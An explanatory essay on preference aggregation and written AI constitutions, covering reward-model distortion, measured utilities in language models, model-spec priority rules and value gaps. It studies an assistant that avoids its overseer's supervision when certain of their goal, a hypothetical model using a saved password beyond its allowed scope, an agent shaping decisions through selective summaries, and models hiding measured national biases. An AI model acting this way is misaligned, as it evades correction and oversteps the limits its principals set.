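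Inconsistent annotators reveal more than consistent ones about how strongly they prefer an answer. Suppose someone picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.1 more to them, and almost always when it is worth 0.9 more. How often they pick it then gives some information about the strength of their preference. If they always noticed the smallest difference, they would pick the better answer every time, however much better it was, and their choices would give no information about strength.

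Economists measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the chosen method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Gölz and colleagues, whose results are included in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and use η to measure how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When η is large and the AI system is free to always give the top-scoring answer, the distortion of Bradley–Terry training is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². No method that asks each person for one comparison can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. If η is 100, even the best such method would achieve only about a fiftieth of the possible welfare in the worst case.

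Collecting more information from each person would reduce the loss. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split into two equal camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild assumptions, and that the time people take to choose can also indicate how much they care.

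### A lottery over answers

One method achieves the lower limit of about η/2, but it does not give answers scores. It uses a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability so that no single answer or other lottery would beat it on average in votes. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer X to Y, 65 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 70 per cent prefer Z to X. The maximal lottery gives X with probability 3/9, Y with 4/9 and Z with 2/9. Against X, Y loses by 20 percentage points and Z wins by 40, so the lottery's average margin is (4/9) × (−20) + (2/9) × 40 = 0. Its margins against Y and Z are also zero.

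Some developers train AI systems to approach such a lottery by making each version compete against earlier ones. This avoids ranking X, Y and Z when the majority preferences form a cycle. But the lottery sometimes gives each answer in the cycle, and it can't guarantee that all of them are acceptable. When there is no cycle at the top, the lottery follows the majority, so in the example with five annotators it always gives A, which two of the five like least. Near-copies of an answer can still change the probabilities.

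### Annotators who have to choose

People may also find two answers incomparable, as when one is more helpful and the other is safer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an annotator who must choose anyway can look irrational even if she is fully rational. They assume that she values two things, and that each time she has to compare incomparable answers, the relative weight she gives those things varies slightly and randomly around some usual value.

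Suppose answer 1 is 5 points more helpful than answer 2 but 4 points less safe. If a rater puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, she picks answer 1 when 5w − 4(1 − w) is positive, which means w is above 4/9. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks answer 1 about 71 per cent of the time and answer 2 the rest. If one answer is both more helpful and safer, she always picks it. To anyone fitting a single score to her choices, she looks like someone with one clear goal who makes mistakes, especially when the trade-off is large.

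This matters if an AI system uses the score to decide whether to let the annotator overrule it. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, the system tries to do what is best for her. If it is certain of her goal and treats her changes of mind as mistakes, asking her can only make things worse, so it avoids her supervision. Letting annotators say that two answers are incomparable, and learning several scores instead of one, solves this problem for a rational annotator, because deferring to her is then never a worse choice.

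Current AI systems don't use this calculation to decide whether to defer, so the proof doesn't predict what they will do. But it does identify a flaw in the data. A vote someone cast because she made a mistake looks the same as one she cast because she was torn, and only the mistake is a reason to trust her less.

### Exchange rates between lives

Reward models score answers rather than worlds, but researchers can ask a trained AI system about worlds directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and put the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome o a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o), and chose these numbers so that the formula

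probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

fitted the answers as well as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The fit was better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, saving one person from the second is worth as much as saving ten from the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the curves implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. American lives also ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked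 outright.

Most people would find these exchange rates repugnant, but it is less clear that GPT-4o would act on them. It was asked which state of the world it would prefer, and a reply of "A" doesn't mean it would let the people in option B die. When the question includes what happens to both groups, the exchange rates move much closer to one to one.

Tests on newer models also found that the rates depend on how the question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices between 50 outcomes, either plainly or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about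 2.5 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.7 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked plainly.

Forced choices hide indecision in machines, as they do in people. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Each model gave one of these two answers in 48 to 100 per cent of its replies. Leaving out those replies made the rest better predictors of the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For one version of Meta's Llama, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. So a complete ranking fitted to forced choices may be largely a product of the method.

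The fitted utilities may not affect the quality of a model's work either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Among that model's outcomes about countries, saving 60 Kenyans ranked near the top and saving one Saudi ranked near the bottom. The paper then used 8,400 blind comparisons to test whether models did better work when an outcome with a higher utility was at stake, and found that they didn't. This is somewhat reassuring about effort, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it had to decide whom to save.

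No impossibility theorem forces a model to value some nationalities above others, because a complete ranking can count every life equally. A large language model is also surely flexible enough to represent equal weights, so the most likely cause is the training data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the text that models learn from before any human feedback, because models from different companies have increasingly similar utilities as they become more capable.

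Human feedback can add its own distortions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines harm ratings for pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Any difference between the ratings in a pair must come from the wording, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to reward or penalise the wording too.

A developer can often tell which kind of problem caused a bad verdict. If rewording the question changes people's votes, the problem is in the data, and a larger reward model would only reproduce the mistake more faithfully. If the votes are stable and unanimous but the model's scores contradict them, a more flexible model or better-chosen comparisons should help. But if stable majorities form a cycle, any ranking without ties must overrule at least one of them, so the developer has to decide which majority to overrule.

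## What do the results mean for written AI constitutions?

When majorities conflict, a developer can also write down the decision instead of leaving it to a fitted score. A constitution does this in ordinary language, for instance by requiring a model to be honest even if a white lie would please the user. This rule isn't a formal specification of values, because it doesn't rank outcomes. But the theorems can still apply to a model trained on it if the model's choices are consistent enough.

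### From words to a ranking

Suppose a trained model choosing among worlds A, B and C from the original cycle always picks exactly one world from any menu, and removing a world it didn't pick never changes its pick. These two conditions are enough to rule out a cycle. If the model picked B over A, C over B, and A over C, any pick from the full menu would break the second condition. Removing C would change a pick of A to B, removing A would change a pick of B to C, and removing B would change a pick of C to A.

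So a model that meets both conditions has a complete ranking of the three worlds and must violate one of the three principles behind the cycle, even if its constitution never mentions population size. Training determines which principle it violates, perhaps by accident, because the developers may never have considered the question.

Current models are probably not this consistent. Trhlik and colleagues found that models trade one outcome for another at different rates depending on the writing task. A model can also decline to choose, in which case the theorems constrain whoever chooses instead.

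Declining is harder for a model that works as an agent. OpenAI (2025) noted in an October version of its Model Spec that asking users to confirm every step would often be impractical. For example, after a few hundred decisions, an agent that awards a charity's small grants every week will have traded better teaching for a few children against school meals for many. Someone could estimate the exchange rate between the two from the agent's records, even if nobody wrote one down.

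### Who overrules whom

The newest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that few people would object to any of these values but that they often conflict.

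OpenAI settles many conflicts by ranking instructions according to who gave them. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. Its five levels are:

| Level | Who gives the instructions | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | Don't help anyone make a bomb |
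| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | Extra rules for younger users |
| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model | OpenAI | Give pupils hints, not solutions |
| User | People who use the product | Developers and OpenAI | "Solve this problem for me" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Anyone, even by implication | Don't swear (unless the user wants a realistic pirate) |

Under the October 2025 version, the model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. For example, if a developer has told the model to give hints and a pupil orders it to ignore that and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

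Users and developers can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules. For example, the model should be objective by default, but a user can explicitly ask it to argue for one side. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version keeps this arrangement and sets firm limits only where people need protection.

Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, which makes them easier to combine than the conditions in the theorems. A model can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, so they can conflict only with a rule that requires it to act. Under the October 2025 version, the model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict.

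Giving no answer isn't always harmless. OpenAI's public commitments include both protecting people's privacy and giving them easy access to critical safety information. Suppose someone needs a warning that contains private information about a violent neighbour. If both commitments were root rules, the model would give no answer, and the person would remain in danger.

### Why the model isn't supposed to benefit humanity

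In March 2026, OpenAI explained why benefiting humanity is the company's goal rather than one its models should pursue on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It preferred that models follow the chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

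A model told to benefit humanity would need a view about which futures are better, including futures with different numbers of people. Telling it to follow its user's instructions instead avoids most of the questions the theorems address, since helping with a spreadsheet, for example, requires no such view.

But the goal of benefiting humanity still has some influence. OpenAI wants its broader aims to help resolve ambiguities in the Spec, and the October 2025 version let the model consider the benefit to humanity when interpreting a principle. The model could also act directly for humanity's benefit if someone explicitly told it to. If a government asked such a model for the population policy with the best long-term results, the model would have to ask what "best" meant or rank the outcomes itself.

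### A van, a queue and a password

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks aims rather than sources of instructions. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

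A hypothetical case shows what such orders can settle. A health service uses a model to schedule its only medicine van. In a single message, the service tells the model to make urgent deliveries first and never to leave anyone waiting more than three days. Only a human supervisor can authorise a second van.

First, a patient with a routine order asks to jump the queue. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the health service is the developer and the patient is a user, so the request fails.

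Then an urgent order arrives when another patient has already waited three days, and the van can make only one of the two deliveries. Both rules have the same authority and came in the same message, so the model can't choose between them by rank or timing. It has to work out what the health service would want, or ask. Microsoft's priority order doesn't help either, because each delivery is compatible with human control.

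If the health service ranked urgency strictly above waiting time and urgent orders filled the van every day, routine patients would never get their medicine, however many were waiting. It could instead give an urgent order 10 points and a routine order one point for each day of waiting, so a routine order would go ahead of an urgent one after more than ten days. This avoids the extreme result, but somebody has to choose the point values.

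OpenAI can also settle more conflicts by adding levels. The *Model Release Notes* record that its fixed rules and system messages had the same authority until September 2025, when it gave the fixed rules their own level. In the newest version, it moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. OpenAI could settle every conflict by rank only if it gave each rule its own level, and each rule would then override every rule below it regardless of the stakes.

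Finally, the supervisor stops answering, and the model finds a saved password that would let it authorise a second van itself. Under Microsoft's draft, it must not use the password, so one patient goes without medicine. OpenAI's October 2025 rules also required the model to stay within its agreed scope of action, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest.

Many people would want an exception if the patient might die. But a model that breaks into systems whenever it judges the stakes high enough is dangerous if its judgment is poor or someone deceives it. OpenAI's October 2025 text addressed deception by stating that a plea that thousands will die unless the model complies should not change how it interprets a higher-level rule.

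Whether such a rule saves lives depends on how often the pleas are true. Suppose one plea in a million is true and complying with it would save a thousand people. Complying with every plea would then save an average of 0.001 lives per plea. If one false plea in a hundred came from someone who would use the answer to kill one person, complying would also cause about 0.01 deaths per plea, ten times as many as it prevented, so refusing is better. But if one plea in a thousand were true, complying would save an average of one life per plea, and a strict rule would still require refusal.

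This is the same insensitivity to stakes found in lexical views about populations. No impossibility theorem requires a developer to accept it, since the developer could allow an exception when the evidence and danger exceed some level. But people would then learn what evidence to fake to trigger the exception.

### Where models disagree

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues searched for conflicts that constitutions don't settle. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios, each designed to force a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from several companies. They scored how strongly each response favoured each value and measured disagreement by the spread of the models' scores. The models diverged markedly in over 70,000 scenarios.

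That is nearly a quarter of the total, but the scenarios were designed to be hard, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Some of the disagreement also arises because companies want different behavior from their models.

The results for OpenAI's models are more informative, because the company wants them all to follow one document, the Model Spec. All five models that the researchers tested failed to comply with it in the same 9.7 per cent of high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7 per cent of low-disagreement ones. If the models had failed independently and equally often, each would have had to fail in about 63 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios to produce that overlap, so a shared cause is more likely.

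The shared cause could be the wording of the Spec, where Zhang and colleagues found some principles that contradict each other and others that are ambiguous. It could also be the training. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to the Spec, and that a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations.

Neither explanation amounts to an impossibility theorem. If every possible answer in some scenario breaks one of two rules, the rules conflict as written, but the developer may be able to add an exception that nobody minds. OpenAI did this for a conflict between being warm and not lying by specifying that the model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. Arrhenius's conditions are different because removing the contradiction means giving up one of them, and each is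 hard to give up.

Unlike Arrhenius's conditions, a vague rule such as "Act with care" doesn't definitely rank any pair of worlds, so an impossibility proof can't use it until somebody makes it more precise.

Conflicts between rules are also easy to miss. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec, which OpenAI describes as covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A tester can check 100 principles one at a time with 100 scenarios, but checking every pair takes 4,950. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that several principles already support the answers in many of its added examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, models will continue to settle many of those cases in ways that nobody wrote down.

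### Is there a right answer to write down?

Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* argues that better drafting can't solve this problem. It draws partly on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality are all genuine but conflict, with no common measure for trading one against another. A formal objective has to weight or rank them anyway, so it misrepresents human values whichever weights or ranking it uses. More data doesn't help, because there is no correct weight to discover. Spizzirri adds that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and that values fixed today won't suit the new situations that advanced AI creates.

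OpenAI accepts much of this. It wrote in March 2026 that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to make moral trade-offs. It also doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour. But it treats these points as reasons to write rules. If a model's only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have no text to debate, and the model would decide for itself where the limits are. With published rules, users can tell whether a surprising answer was intended, and object if it was.

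This is a good reply if a constitution is, like a speed limit, a public agreement, in this case about how a machine should behave. Nobody thinks a limit of 70 miles an hour strikes the one correct balance between journey times and lives, but people can accept it because they know what it is and can campaign to change it. Berlin's view counts against a developer who claims to have captured human values in a document, but OpenAI doesn't claim that.

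Revising the rules also weakens the objection that they are fixed. OpenAI updated the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, and compares its clarifications to case law, which settles disputes that a constitution's drafters didn't foresee. But under the October 2025 version, each model was to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones, so revisions help with the next model more than with those already in use.

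The reply is weaker for trade-offs that nobody has published. When a text leaves a conflict to good judgment, training may still give the model a fairly stable way of resolving it. Users can't read that trade-off in the Spec, and OpenAI may not know what it is. The same model may apply it in millions of conversations, whereas a million human advisers would differ in how they weigh the values. If Berlin is right that several ways of weighing them are reasonable, this uniformity is a loss even when the model's way is reasonable.

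Defaults that users can change restore some of the variety. Someone who prefers blunt criticism to kindness can ask for it, and the model can comply without ranking the two. This works best when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, only the landlord can change the defaults, so any protection for the tenant has to come from a trade-off the developer has already made, in writing or through training.

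## What happens when gaps are left on purpose?

Developers who don't want to settle a trade-off can leave it open. Suppose hospital staff write rules for an AI assistant that allocates scarce drugs. They might forget that patients care about their eyesight as well as their survival, which would be an oversight. They might consider both and state that neither a few years of life nor decades of sight takes priority, which marks the comparison as undecided. Or they might explicitly delegate such decisions to the doctor on duty.

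Only the undecided comparison and the delegated decision are value gaps, because the authors knew about them. An oversight leaves no gap in the ranking. If the assistant maximises years of survival, it still ranks every pair of allocations, but it gives eyesight no value.

### Values left out by mistake

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens when a machine optimises an objective that omits something people value. In their example, the designers of a content platform care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. They compete for limited attention and space, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue plus engagement. With made-up starting figures, the platform might develop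 like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine makes things better, because revenue and engagement are low and a small loss of diversity raises them a lot. After the second row, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain, but the machine's score keeps rising.

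Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower one further to gain a little more revenue. They also give conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

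The designers could avoid the loss by stopping the machine at the second row. They could also keep revising its objective to include whatever would benefit people most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

Sometimes it is better to reward less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows an example from economics. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better.

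Including every value in the objective isn't enough either, because the machine may trade them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but please customers less. The manager will end up at a point where it can't improve one without reducing the other, but one such point is the extreme where it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. If the possible outcomes are bounded, the worst possible result of such an objective is the worst of these points.

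Testing may not catch the problem. In another model by Cross and colleagues, the world can vary continuously, and the test requires the machine's values to match people's almost everywhere. There is always an objective that passes this test but still gives the worst outcome the highest score, because it differs greatly from people's values only in a tiny region. Cross and colleagues admit that such an objective is rather unnatural, and they don't prove that training is likely to produce it.

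These results show why a developer can't create a deliberate gap by leaving a term out of a formula. Omitting the term gives it a weight of zero, so the machine will optimise as if it didn't matter. A deliberate gap needs a separate instruction about what to do when a case falls within it.

### Agreeing without a theory

One reason to leave gaps is that people who will never agree on how to weigh values against each other can often agree on particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may agree to protect endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature and others because they want stable ecosystems or hope to find new medicines. Similarly, the 29 signatories of the statement on the Repugnant Conclusion agreed on its text although they disagreed about whether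 the conclusion is true.

Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by the punishment they deserve, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to set the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how small differences in punishment affect crime. The commission adopted neither theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences, giving specific reasons where it departed from them.

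People can also agree on a principle and leave its application open. Legislators who can't agree on how safe a factory must be may still require "feasible" precautions and let an agency work out what that means. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein argues that agreements on abstract principles are crucial for making constitutions, and agreements on particular practices for living under them. An AI constitution's instruction to act with care is an agreement on an abstract principle.

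Sunstein admits that agreement doesn't make a result right. The average past sentences the commission used may have reflected judges' prejudices. An assistant that copied a hospital's past allocations could reproduce the hospital's neglect of poorer patients.

### How contracts work with gaps

Business contracts have gaps too. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that some gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill the gap.

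Leaving gaps in a contract works because contracts rely on outside institutions. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that a court or her employer would blame her for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. A robot with the same contract as its reward function would knock the vase over.

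Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical supplies that injured people urgently need, the worker should probably break the vase to save time, unless perhaps it is a sacred object and the injured people would rather wait. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that aligned machines will need to predict, as people do, which actions a community would condemn. Until machines can do this reliably, leaving a gap for a machine to fill is riskier than leaving it for a person.

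### One dose and two patients

Suppose the hospital has one dose of a drug left, which expires in two days. Farah, who is 85, will soon die without it and would live about five more years with it. Leon, who is 20, will survive either way but will go blind without it. The hospital's rules rank treating either patient above treating neither, but leave the choice between Farah and Leon undecided. The assistant could follow any of five rules:

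| Rule | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Farah dies and Leon goes blind | Worse than treating either of them |
| Follow a fixed default, such as saving lives first | Farah gets the dose | Patients like Leon always lose |
| Ask the doctor on duty | Depends on the doctor | Takes time, and another doctor might choose differently |
| Draw lots | Each has an even chance | Ignores everything else about the patients |
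| Wait a day for test results | The results may settle the choice | Farah may die first |

Doing nothing is a sensible default when acting might harm someone and waiting harms nobody. Here, though, it is the only option the rules clearly rank below the others. The legal reference site FindLaw describes a similar problem in contract law. A court could refuse to enforce any contract with gaps, but refusing would itself be a default rule.

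A fixed default is quick, and patients can know it in advance. But it closes the gap, because a rule that always puts life first ranks five years of life above sixty years of sight. The doctor may know things that the people who wrote the rules couldn't, such as that Farah has already refused further treatment. Drawing lots treats both patients equally, even if one has a much stronger claim. A weighted lottery could account for such differences, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

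Waiting also affects who gets the dose. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Farah dies overnight, before anyone has decided, and an independent 50 per cent chance that the tests show that the drug can help only one of them. Then there is a 40 per cent chance that Farah survives and the tests settle the matter, and a 40 per cent chance that the assistant faces the same choice a day later.

A hospital can combine these rules. It might tell the assistant to ask the doctor and, if she doesn't answer within an hour, to draw lots between the two patients. This keeps the benefit of her knowledge without letting both patients lose when she is asleep.

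### When an assistant will ask

An assistant that reliably follows the rules will ask the person it serves when the rules require it. One that instead calculates what would be best for that person will ask only when it expects asking to help. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which an assistant has thought of a change to the current plan and can make the change, keep the plan, or ask the person, who accepts or refuses.

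Suppose keeping the plan is worth 0 to her. As far as the assistant knows, the change is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, so making it without asking is worth 2 on average. If she always knows which it is, she will accept only good changes, and asking is worth 5. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth

½ × [10(1 − e) − 6e] = 5 − 8e.

The assistant should therefore ask if she errs less than 37.5 per cent of the time.

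Suppose the assistant is certain that the change is worth 10. Asking is worth only 10(1 − e), so it is never better than making the change without asking, and it is worse if she ever errs. The assistant will calculate this even if its certainty is mistaken. When people make mistakes, an assistant therefore has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about their preferences, and uncertainty isn't always enough.

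Benavoli and colleagues prove this in a more realistic model, where people err more often when two options are close in value. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which the assistant learned from 30 imperfect choices. Assistants that estimated their own uncertainty sometimes asked, whereas one that relied on a single best guess never did. Questions also interrupt people, which can be counted as a penalty for asking. In the example, if that penalty is more than 3, the assistant won't ask even a person who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep supervising the assistant shouldn't penalise questions.

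The result is less helpful when the person finds the options incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she then keeps the current plan unless the change is better. If the plan is to treat Farah, Farah gets the dose, because switching to Leon isn't better. Likewise, Leon gets it if the plan is to treat him. The assistant defers to the doctor in both cases, but whoever wrote the first plan has chosen the patient.

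The result also depends on the assistant and the doctor agreeing about the facts. If they disagree about how likely the drug is to work, for example, the assistant may have a reason not to ask, even if it wants exactly what she wants.

### Who fills the gap?

Leaving a gap gives power to whoever fills it. Sunstein notes that when lawmakers agree only on a general principle, people who took no part in the agreement often do the key work of applying it. In the hospital, a board that can't agree about Farah and Leon leaves the choice to whichever doctor is on duty, and the public may never learn how that doctor decided.

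The doctor's authority may also be weaker than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. If the doctor sees only the assistant's summary, she has the formal authority, but the assistant may have much of the real authority. A summary that mentions Farah's age but not that she is raising a grandchild could determine the outcome.

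Publishing reasons makes this power easier to check. If the doctor records only that Leon came before Farah, her family has little to dispute. If the doctor adds that Leon would have lived with blindness for sixty years, they can question whether that outweighs a life. The next doctor can also see that the reason wouldn't apply to a 90-year-old who was going blind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises preference orderings because they record what people choose but not why. It proposes structured descriptions of values that include the reasons, though it describes this as still mostly theoretical. A published reason can be a pretext, but the hospital can compare it with the doctor's other decisions.

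### From precedents to a ranking

If each decision becomes a precedent, the gaps may gradually close. Suppose an agency has to choose among the three worlds in the original cycle. A has a million excellent lives, B adds 999 million lives barely worth living, and C has a billion equal lives only slightly better than the ones B adds. The agency starts with one firm judgment, that C is better than B, and leaves A unranked against both.

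Suppose the agency's first case is a choice between A and B. It chooses B, because B only adds lives worth living. By transitivity, C is then better than A, which is the repugnant verdict. But if the first case had been a choice between A and C, the agency might have chosen A for its excellent lives. A would then also be better than B, which violates the Mere Addition Principle. The order in which the cases arrive determines which principle the agency breaks. Sunstein acknowledges that such path dependence, as well as cycles, can arise when members of a court or commission decide for different reasons, but he leaves the problem aside.

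Precedents are safer if people can revise them. When the agency notices that its first decision implies that C is better than A, it can overturn that decision before anyone acts on the implication. Sunstein thinks this openness has helped the law of equality improve, because judges can come to find an old analogy, such as one between homosexual relations and incest, bizarre. He also points out that different areas of law, such as contracts and accidental harm, follow principles that don't fully cohere. A large body of precedents therefore need not become one complete ranking.

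Revision has its own drawbacks. A patient treated in June may get different treatment from a patient who had the same illness in March, and frequent reversals could lead to losses like those in a money pump.

The theorems would apply to a doctor who decided every conceivable case consistently, just as they apply to a machine. Asking more people wouldn't help either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer from Arrow's work that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgments about which values to pursue, so it will conflict with what some people value.

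But nobody has to decide every conceivable case. The doctor has to choose between Farah and Leon, and she can do so without a view about a trillion dull lives. Sunstein adds that when judges avoid grand theories, the losing side can accept the result more easily. "They lose a decision, but not the world", he writes, because they may still win another case on their own principles. That is a good reason to leave gaps when a town chooses between a park and a library, but a much weaker one when the person who loses out will die, since a later change of mind can't help Farah. For choices like the doctor's, a hospital has more reason to agree on a public rule in advance, even if the rule is only to draw lots.
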